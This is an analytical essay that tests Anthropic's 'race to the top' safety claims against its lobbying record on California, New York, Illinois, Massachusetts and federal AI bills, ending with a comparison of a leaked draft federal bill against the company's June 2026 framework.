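# Anthropic's Policy Advocacy as a Test of Its Race to the Top Claims

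## What Anthropic means by a race to the top, and what its lobbying could show

Anthropic is an American AI company that builds the Claude family of language models. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, which means it is legally committed to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

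Anthropic says that AI could cause a catastrophe, yet it is one of the few companies that build the most capable AI models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reconciles the two by arguing that good safety practice by a leading company pushes competitors to match it and lawmakers to require it. He calls this the "race to the top". His argument implies that the industry is safer with Anthropic in it. If he is wrong, Anthropic is mostly one more company speeding up a technology that it considers dangerous.

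Much of the evidence on a race to the top is inside AI companies, where outsiders can't see it. Outsiders can see more of it in regulation, where they can read bills and the letters companies write about them, and check whether a law binds a company. If Anthropic means what it says, it should back binding rules even when they work against its interests, so its lobbying is a fair place to check.

### From one company's practice to everyone's law

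The race to the top claim has four steps. Anthropic stays at or near the frontier, it adopts a safety practice that its rivals lack, and the rivals copy the practice. Lawmakers then require it, which extends it to companies that would never have copied it by choice.

Anthropic at first defended its place near the frontier on research grounds. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some dangers may appear only in near-human-level systems and that some safety methods work only on large models. The essay does not use the phrase "race to the top", and the company was then rather reluctant to lead. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, held it back for safety research, and begun releasing models only once the gap between its models and the public state of the art was smaller.

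In public, Anthropic has since moved from wanting to study frontier models to wanting to lead. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "because you can pull others upward with more force". He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field and, in a footnote, that the mechanism still works from behind, though less powerfully. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the accusation that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. Outsiders can hardly check what the leaders said in private.

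Amodei's main example of how rivals come to copy a practice is hiring. When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to say so to the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that those companies then almost always take much more interest in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. His account is first-hand, but he is an interested party and names no particular practice. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite the practice whether or not it moved them. Rivals might then copy whichever practices sound best in an interview.

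Mowshowitz has a more serious objection, which accepts that the mechanism works. He argues that Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so induces its rivals to do both. In his view, that is a bad trade if the "top" is still well short of safe.

Of its practices, Anthropic most wanted others to copy its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023. The RSP is a safety framework, a developer's written plan for testing models for catastrophic risks and acting on the results. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter safeguards at each higher level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the policy's most notable part its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not comply with the safeguards its models required. At the launch, Anthropic hoped the policy might create a "race to the top"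 dynamic if other frontier labs adopted it as a standard.

A more recent case shows the whole sequence. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and in the same passage called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. By November, a White House accord had advocated similar steps across the industry.

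### What Amodei asked of the Senate in 2023

On 25 July 2023, two months before the RSP, Amodei testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) described the safety features of the newly launched Claude 2 as a contribution to a "race to the top" and called for substantial legislation.

Amodei wanted the government to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models on companies' servers, and to hold companies like his own to stringent cybersecurity standards. He also wanted public money for the science of measuring AI systems, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology oversee the work. His largest request was for a "testing and auditing regime". New models would have to pass safety tests at checkpoints during training and again before release, and the tests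 would prioritize national security risks such as biological weapons. Seven companies had just voluntarily committed to the White House to do some testing of this kind. Amodei said legislation could go further by mandating the tests for all models and requiring models to pass them before deployment. He added that such standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

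This is a high baseline for everything Anthropic has asked for since, because a government that can keep a model off the market until it passes a test has something close to a licensing power. Yet for the next few years Anthropic concentrated on a much weaker measure, transparency laws, which make developers disclose safety plans, test results and incidents without setting requirements for what the plans contain.

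In June 2026, when he returned to asking for binding rules, Amodei explained the earlier, modest measures in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so early legislation might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He also wrote that these measures "felt like all that was possible".

The worry about premature rules is reasonable, and Amodei had already told the Senate in 2023 that the science of testing was in its infancy. But he concluded then that the government should both fund the science and mandate the tests. The remark about what was possible is a judgement about politics. A company may be right to ask only for what it can get, but its requests are then no longer a good guide to what it thinks the risk requires.

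### Why law came to matter more

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the company's pledge to pause on its own. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old policy had a binary trigger that required Anthropic to stop training past a certain capability threshold unless it could be certain of safety. The new policy allows a more flexible response. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

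The new text opens with recommendations for the whole industry, including that a developer whose models reach certain capabilities should make a strong case that they do not appreciably raise the odds of a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to promote these recommendations but does not commit to following them unilaterally. The old policy had presented some of them as unilateral commitments, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still separates the industry recommendations from the company's own commitments.

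This looks like a partial failure of the race to the top. The pause pledge was about the most demanding practice that Anthropic could have offered its rivals to copy, and Kaplan's reason for dropping it was that the rivals were not holding back. Recruits and customers may well shame a company into publishing a risk report, but they seem much less able to make it stop training. Imitation therefore doesn't look able to spread practices that would make a company lose its lead, which leaves law as the way to do it.

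This also raises the standard for Anthropic's lobbying. A company that says it can't hold back because its competitors won't has a strong reason to want a law that restrains all of them. If it lobbies only weakly for such a law, its excuse becomes less believable.

Anthropic still exercises some unilateral restraint. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. In the same announcement, he proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic itself will try 14 days, which gives a rough idea of the gap between what it will do alone and what it wants of everyone.

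### Five predictions

If the race to the top drives Anthropic's policy work and functions as Amodei says, the things listed below should appear in the record. The list is an outside reading of the company's claim, and Anthropic might dispute parts of it.

1. Anthropic backs binding rules. Voluntary codes and calls for "a conversation" don't count.
2. It backs them when support is costly, meaning that the rule would bind or burden the company beyond what it already does, or that backing it risks the company's money or political standing.
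3. Its private lobbying matches its public words. Amendments and draft bills matter more here than essays.
4. Rivals move towards its positions, in their own lobbying as well as in their statements.
5. Its demands grow as the evidence of risk grows.

Cost is the hardest of these to judge. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI published nine criticisms of Anthropic, prompted by a leaked draft of a federal bill, and Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially. For example, Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, quotes Amodei's estimate that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Calvin's criticisms covered $500 billion of deals for computing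 power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the February change to the RSP, among other things. Amodei called the computing deals and the research spending ordinary business, defended the RSP change as necessary flexibility, and conceded that the company could have handled some other items better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that Amodei's nine decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

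Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened after it announced the November delay, according to Nolan. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be careful about calling every act of restraint a sacrifice. The sensible test is what the company could expect to lose when it made the decision.

The prediction about rivals poses a different difficulty, which is showing that Anthropic caused any change. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic's peers were coming to agree with positions it had advocated for years. They may have been, but the models had also become visibly more dangerous, which would change people's minds whether or not Anthropic existed.

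### Other explanations for the same record

The simplest alternative explanation is commercial self-interest. Rules that require what Anthropic already does create little extra work for it but some for its rivals, and a slowdown benefits whichever company is ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026.

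A more specific accusation is regulatory capture, in which a company seeks regulation so it can shape it to hurt competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing capture by stirring up fear. A company with that aim would want rules with high fixed costs and no exemption for small firms, since a start-up can't afford a compliance department.

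A third possibility is that Anthropic's policy positions might be partly a way to keep its safety-minded staff. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company by November 2026, and Nolan reports that a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside its headquarters. If retention is a motive, the positions should be visible and come when discontent is high. Patient work on a bill's enforcement clauses would be harder to explain this way, because few employees would hear of it.

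A lot of evidence fits all of these accounts as well as the race to the top. The clearest example is Anthropic's support for a transparency law that mirrors its existing practice, and essays about danger are another. Its support for controls on chip exports to China doesn't help much more in telling the accounts apart, because the controls hold back Chinese competitors whatever the motive.

Profiting from safety does not count against Anthropic's claim either. Amodei says that the race to the top uses "market-like forces", so safety is meant to benefit the company, partly by helping it hire. A critic who shows that a policy position helped Anthropic recruit has described how the race is supposed to work. The informative cases are those where safety conflicts with Anthropic's advantage.

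Support for a rule that could block or delay Anthropic's own models is one such case, particularly if the state can act before any harm has happened. Self-interest is a difficult explanation for that support unless the company expects the rule to hurt its rivals more. Support for exempting small developers would be evidence against regulatory capture. Private drafts help test every explanation, because a company performing for its staff or the public has no reason to do so in documents they won't see. Consistency over time is also useful evidence. Anthropic had only recently begun to release models when it testified in 2023, and it had a lead to protect when it called for a slowdown in 2026. Neither is clear evidence alone, since a company that is behind may also welcome a rule that stops the leader, but a position held in both circumstances is harder to attribute to competitive advantage.

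### Can a developer also be an advocate?

Anthropic's lobbying might be self-defeating even if the company is sincere. The policy writer Anton Leicht makes roughly this argument in *Anthropic Against Itself*, from late 2025, which lists four roles the company was trying to play: frontier developer, neutral authority on what AI can do, policy advocate, and political renegade at a distance from the Trump administration. He takes the first role as given, since a company that falls behind loses its place in the debate, but the problems start with the role of neutral authority.

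A frontier developer sees misuse and near-misses before anybody else, so it is one of the few actors that can credibly raise an alarm. But if it is also campaigning for a law, its opponents will discount the alarm. That tempts the developer to publish something more alarming, which they will discount further. Leicht does not think Anthropic exaggerates, and he calls the suspicions about its transparency strategy somewhat exaggerated, but he argues that the perception still makes its warnings less credible. It also hurts Anthropic's advocacy, which sceptics can dismiss as partisan, and its business, because the administration controls export prospects and federal support for data centres. He thinks Anthropic should do less politics and protect its standing as a source of information.

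The best reply starts from Leicht's concession that a bill is harder to call toxic to industry once Anthropic accepts it. A safety charity can't provide that kind of cover. Information may also go unused if nobody advocates for acting on it, which is a serious problem for a company that expects transformative AI within a few years. And Anthropic doesn't have to fill the neutral role itself. If outside evaluators work inside the company and can publish what they find, they can raise the alarm while Anthropic goes on lobbying. That arrangement postdates Leicht's essay and answers much of it, provided the evaluators are free to report unwelcome findings.

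It does not resolve Leicht's doubt about whether the advocacy achieves much. He notes that Anthropic's attempt at a compromise on California's SB 1047 failed, and he suspects that the state's later transparency law, SB 53, would have passed without the company's help.

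## State safety bills in California and beyond

Anthropic's first real chance to back a binding rule came in California in 2024, when State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to adopt a safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol" (SSP). The SSP would have had to meet certain standards, such as including enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If an SSP fell short, the state could have sued for large penalties before anyone was hurt (pre-harm enforcement). A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have written guidance that developers had to consider.

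Anthropic wrote two letters about SB 1047, and people often confuse them. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as it stood but would if the legislature made a long list of changes. The legislature made some of them. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom, in a letter signed by Amodei, that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

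### The July proposal

Anthropic wanted to replace most pre-harm enforcement with deterrence. Its proposal had three steps:

1. A developer training a model that costs more than $100 million must write and publish an SSP. The state does not prescribe what is in it.
2. The state enforces honesty. It can act against a developer that fails to publish or implement its SSP, or that makes materially false statements about it. It can also act when a catastrophe is imminent.
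3. If a catastrophe happens, the quality of the SSP helps decide whether the developer took reasonable care. A developer whose deficient SSP materially contributed to the disaster shares the liability, even if somebody else misused the model.

Anthropic's reason was that nobody yet knew what best practice was. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the RSP and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A new agency with no experience of building frontier models might well write the wrong rules and lock the industry into them. Liability would leave the choice of precautions to the people who knew most about the technology and give them a reason to choose well.

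The obvious objection to the proposal is that recklessness would go unpunished until people were hurt. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate who has written a long critique of Anthropic, points out that the law punishes reckless driving even when nobody is injured. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, compared the proposal to banning the US drug regulator from requiring clinical trials. Liability is also a weak deterrent when the damage could exceed the developer's assets, which is quite likely for the kind of catastrophe Anthropic had in mind.

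Samin goes too far when he writes that Anthropic opposed pre-harm enforcement of any kind, since step two keeps some. But a developer could have published a weak SSP, followed it faithfully and faced little risk of state action until a disaster was close. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in August, when it told Newsom that transparency alone would let companies declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. It said the law also needed "harder incentives", which liability was supposed to provide.

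The proposal was also a retreat from the mandatory tests in Amodei's 2023 testimony, when best practice was no better understood.

### Was the amended bill "halfway"?

According to The Nation (2024), Wiener welcomed most of Anthropic's suggestions but was reluctant to give up pre-harm enforcement. After the August amendments, he said he believed he had addressed the "core concerns" of Anthropic and many others in the industry (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway" between its own version and the original. Samin thinks this understates what the company got. By his count, the legislature fully met five of Anthropic's requests, partly met three, and refused only one, a longer deadline for reporting incidents.

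The table compares five provisions, with SB 53, the law California passed a year later, in the last column.

| Provision | Original SB 1047 | Anthropic's July request | Amended SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-harm enforcement | State can sue over an inadequate SSP | Only for a missing or ignored SSP, false statements, or imminent catastrophe | Much narrower, but the Attorney General can still seek injunctions before any harm | Fines for breaking disclosure duties or the developer's own framework |
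| New state agency | Frontier Model Division | None | Division removed; some powers pass to the Government Operations Agency | None; existing agencies receive reports |
| Whistleblowers | Broad protection, with rules reaching contractors | Employees only, for false statements or breaches of the SSP | Still too broad, in Anthropic's view | Employees who work on safety risks, for catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law |
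| Customer checks by cloud providers | Required | None | Required | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | Still too short, in Anthropic's view | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

In the amended bill, Anthropic got part of what it wanted on two of these five provisions and was refused on the other three. Samin's count is especially hard to reconcile with the customer checks, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) still listed when it summarised the final SB 1047 a year later.

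Five rows are a small sample, though, since Anthropic's July letter requested six main changes and nine that it called minor. One of the main changes was to make the quality of an SSP count in deciding liability, and Anthropic's August letter lists this among the bill's benefits. Another was to delete a rule on uniform pricing for computing power, and this probably succeeded too, since neither the August letter nor the committee's summary mentions the rule. Anthropic therefore seems to have got two of the six main changes in full, two in part and two not at all.

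"Halfway" is therefore fair as a count of the requests Anthropic won. Weighted by importance, Anthropic did rather better, because the legislature conceded a lot on pre-harm enforcement and the new agency, which Anthropic had put at the top of its July list.

The amended bill was still much stronger than anything a state has passed since. According to the committee's summary, it would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and required developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for repeat offences. Anthropic told Newsom that companies like itself could probably manage the burden.

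### Did Anthropic support SB 1047?

Samin says that Anthropic did not formally support the bill. In Sacramento, supporters of a bill state their position in the subject line of their letters, and the governor's staff sort letters by that line. The subject line of Anthropic's July letter included "SUPPORT IF AMENDED", but that of its August letter had only the bill's name and number. Samin thinks the ambiguity was useful because Anthropic could tell Amazon, a major investor, that it had not supported the bill while telling its own staff that it had.

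He is right about the subject line, and the letter's text matches it. Anthropic lays out the bill's pros and cons but never asks the governor to sign. This did not break a promise, because in July the company had committed to supporting the bill only if the legislature adopted all of its amendments. Still, if Anthropic thought the benefits likely outweighed the costs, asking for a signature would have been a small further step.

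Tegmark also objected that Anthropic's amendments touched on the remit of every committee in the legislature, giving each of them another chance to kill the bill. He called this "a cynical procedural move". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the existing version could blunt America's competitive edge and that the company wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety. The reply did not address his point about committees. The bill left the Appropriations Committee within weeks and went on to pass, so no committee killed it, whatever Anthropic intended.

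Samin relies on unnamed sources for his most damaging claims: that Anthropic tried to kill SB 1047, that its leaders at first told staff a patchwork of state laws would be terrible, and that only internal pressure made the company behave better than its rivals. One defender of Anthropic replied online that the first and last claims were false and that the company was trying to turn a strong but unviable bill into a weaker, viable one. If Samin's account of the staff pressure is right, it supports the theory that Anthropic takes policy positions partly to keep its safety-minded employees. Samin also says that Anthropic fought the customer checks because they affected Amazon, which sells cloud computing. Anthropic did ask for their removal, but on the grounds that they duplicated federal requirements. The letters don't establish which motive was real.

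Most of its rivals were more hostile. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it. Anthropic had also joined TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill, according to the forum post *What is up with Anthropic’s public communications?*

Anthropic's letters probably did not decide the outcome. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Anthropic had defended the bill's focus on large developers.

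### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener drew on their report to write a much narrower bill, SB 53. It is a transparency law, and its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects whistleblowers and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Fines depend on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million each.

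Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three days after legislators amended it. According to the Assembly committee, those amendments and earlier ones cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. Anthropic may not have asked for any of these changes, but it endorsed the weakened bill.

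Anthropic said SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, so its endorsement is poor evidence that it supports rules that burden it. Under the law, a developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework and can't quietly stop publishing. But it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A rule like this would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge in February 2026.

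Anthropic asked for three improvements. It worried that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models, and it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards and regulators to be able to update the rules. These requests go a little beyond its existing practice. They do not include liability, although in 2024 Anthropic had described incentives stronger than disclosure as essential, and its July proposal depended on them. SB 53 contained almost everything Anthropic had asked for in the table above but left out liability, which was supposed to make developers careful. Anthropic praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before and did not mention the omission.

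The endorsement had some political downside for Anthropic. KQED described it as the first large AI company to back the bill, and no other frontier developer appears in the committee's list of registered supporters and opponents. Among trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended. TechNet and its allies complained, among other things, that the revenue threshold exempted small developers even if their models were dangerous. Anthropic had praised the exemption for smaller companies, which is some evidence against the theory that it wants regulation to drive start-ups out of business.

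SB 53 is better evidence that the race to the top can work than that Anthropic is sincere. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic published its RSP, and in 2025 California made such frameworks compulsory. This is the order of events that Amodei's theory predicts, though other causes clearly contributed, including the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks.

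### RAISE and the Illinois audits

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It resembled SB 53 but was stricter in places, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who spoke for the company on policy, publicly criticised the bill. He said key definitions were too broad, 72 hours was too short, and developers might get no chance to correct a deficient safety plan before the state acted. He also said the bill appeared to allow multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies".

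The bill's sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, called parts of this criticism misleading. He replied that RAISE applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing power for a final training run, and that courts typically reserve maximum fines for severe violations. Financial firms already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents, he said, and only a short initial report was necessary. He thought giving developers a right to fix violations before enforcement would make the law toothless.

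Bores had the stronger argument about smaller companies. Anthropic had told Newsom a year earlier that SB 1047, with its own $100 million threshold, would largely exempt smaller players. Samin calls Clark's statement a lie, but that charge requires knowing what Clark believed. The statement was at least a bad argument, and the bill's opponents were already using it. Clark's complaint about the deadline was consistent with what Anthropic had asked for in California.

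Anthropic and OpenAI had both expressed support for the revised RAISE Act by the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but the revisions had brought the bill closer to their positions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the amended act as sharing a template with SB 53, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that an audit requirement was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Anthropic's later support therefore doesn't show that it had changed its mind about the original bill.

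Illinois revived the audit requirement with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer must publish a summary of the result. The state can seek up to $3 million per violation.

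Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI joined the tech lobby's campaign against SB 315. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Anthropic had raised a similar worry about the audits in SB 1047, and this time it obtained changes. The Daily Herald reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying who could act as an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect proprietary information. Lawmakers also delayed the effective date by a year. These requests were fairly modest, and the amendments left the audit in place.

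OpenAI's position had moved further, going within two years from opposing SB 1047 to accepting compulsory audits. Anthropic's example may have contributed, as may the prospect of a law OpenAI liked less. OpenAI was also hedging, since it supported a separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, to limit developers' liability for serious harms, according to Feedbagel's *Illinois Passes SB 315, Requiring Third-Party Safety Audits for Major AI Labs*.

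### Massachusetts divides the developers

An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate voted to go further, with a proposal that would have independent evaluators assess the catastrophic risks of leading developers' models at least every 120 days, using their own judgement instead of the developer's guidelines. The public would see the findings, but the state could not use them to halt development (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

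Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI objected that the required reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks lawmakers feared, and asked states to standardise on the Illinois law. OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared an Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. Google also disagrees with Anthropic about the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

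This is the hardest of Anthropic's positions on state bills to explain as self-interest. The reviews would burden Anthropic as well as its rivals, and an outsider could publish unfavorable findings about its models three times a year. Anthropic promised access for outside evaluators in September, which makes the requirement less burdensome for it than for some rivals, but it had praised the proposal before making that promise. Its support is also consistent with what it told Newsom in 2024, that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. The main reservation is that a bad review could embarrass a developer but not keep a model off the market, so even this proposal falls well short of what Amodei asked of the Senate in 2023.

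Anthropic has remained publicly associated with the proposal. The proposal's sponsor, State Senator Barry Finegold, argued at an Axios event in the autumn that states should act even though regulation ought to be a federal priority. A photograph in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) shows Anthropic's logo on the event's backdrop.

The proposal may never come to a final vote. It is one section of a large economic development bill, and the House version has no AI provisions. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July. If they don't agree by the end of the session on 5 January 2027, the bill lapses.

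## Federal rules and the overriding of state laws

Congress can undo anything Anthropic wins in the states, because federal law can override state law (preemption). In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decision systems. States could still have enforced general laws that treat AI like any other technology, but not most laws written specifically for AI, whether they dealt with deepfakes, hiring software or catastrophic risk. The Senate's version pressured states by tying the ban to federal broadband money.

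The moratorium included no federal rules to replace the state laws, which was unusual. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement.

Amodei criticised the moratorium in The New York Times on 5 June 2025, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He sympathised with the worry about a patchwork of state rules, but thought AI was moving much too fast for a ten-year freeze on those rules without a national policy. He proposed instead a federal transparency standard that would require frontier developers to publish how they test their models and what they do about the risks. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such policies, although no federal statute required it. He also suggested that the standard could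 supersede state laws once Congress adopted it.

The proposed standard would have placed little burden on Anthropic, but the company stood to gain as much as its rivals from the moratorium it opposed, which would have meant ten years without state rules. Most of the industry wanted the moratorium. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep it, and Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic. OpenAI had asked the White House that March for relief from state AI laws.

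On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Anthropic can't take much of the credit, since Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general had also opposed it, and a late compromise between two Republican senators had just collapsed.

### The White House and the $20 million

Anthropic's position put it at odds with an administration that wanted to remove state AI rules. Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture in October 2025, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The immediate cause was the company's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so the order can't be blamed entirely on Anthropic's lobbying, though the lobbying probably didn't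 help.

On 12 February 2026, about two weeks before Trump's order, Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. The group's main opponent is Leading the Future, a much richer network whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Amodei later said Anthropic had funded a counterweight to Leading the Future as part of its fight against an anti-regulation coalition.

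Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in the same week, so $20 million was a small financial sacrifice. The political risk was larger, because Anthropic depends on the government for contracts and export decisions and was now paying to defeat the industry's preferred candidates.

### The turn of June 2026

For two years Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough, because "now the risks are clearly here". His main evidence was the hacking ability of Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview. He expected biological risks to follow, and perhaps serious risks from models acting on their own. He wanted Congress to regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, by requiring technical tests and letting the government block or reverse a release.

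The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay, covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations (FLOP) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It covers more developers than SB 53 because its computing threshold is ten times lower and its spending test includes developers with little revenue.

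Within six months after the law is enacted, each developer would have to bring in an independent evaluator to examine four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, and would publish a review identifying where it disagreed with the company.

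Anthropic was less definite about blocking models. It labelled most of its provisions "recommended" but presented the power to block as a set of "possible approaches". It also said policymakers could start with a lighter version. An agency might act when an evaluation was missing, rushed or done by an unqualified evaluator, or when it found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency might impose a remedy itself or have to sue for one.

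Anthropic, by contrast, set strict conditions for overriding state laws. It said Congress should preempt them only if the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, federal law should displace only state rules that perform the same functions, and any ambiguity should be resolved in the states' favour. A year earlier, Amodei had been willing to let a transparency standard alone supersede state laws.

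Anthropic's August 2024 letter to Newsom said that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three years, and the framework came 22 months later, which is consistent with that timing. This is some evidence of good faith, because a company that had made the promise only to delay regulation could easily have found reasons to delay again. But it had also become easier to ask for regulation. Policymakers were more open to action, by Amodei's own account, and Trump had signed an executive order giving the government a somewhat greater role in AI. The framework was also only partly prescriptive, since it required tests but did not set the level of safety a model had to reach.

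### What Anthropic gave to Congress

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. The draft is more informative than a public framework, which shows what a company is willing to ask for publicly. The table compares the draft with the June framework, using the accounts of the draft by Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

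| | June framework | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate | Evaluators with no financial interest in the developer; government to explore licensing, ratings and random assignment | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves; the developer may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| Grounds for blocking a model | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
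| Who decides | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | A federal court, after Commerce makes its own case |
| State laws that fall | None, unless the federal law matches the framework's strongest measures | Frontier AI laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 |

The draft was weaker than the framework in every row. In the second row, both use SB 53's numbers to define a catastrophe, but the draft also requires that the danger be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The framework would have let an agency hold back a developer's next model because the last evaluation was a sham, whereas under the draft the agency would apparently have had to wait until disaster was close. Anthropic proposed much the same limit for SB 1047 in July 2024.

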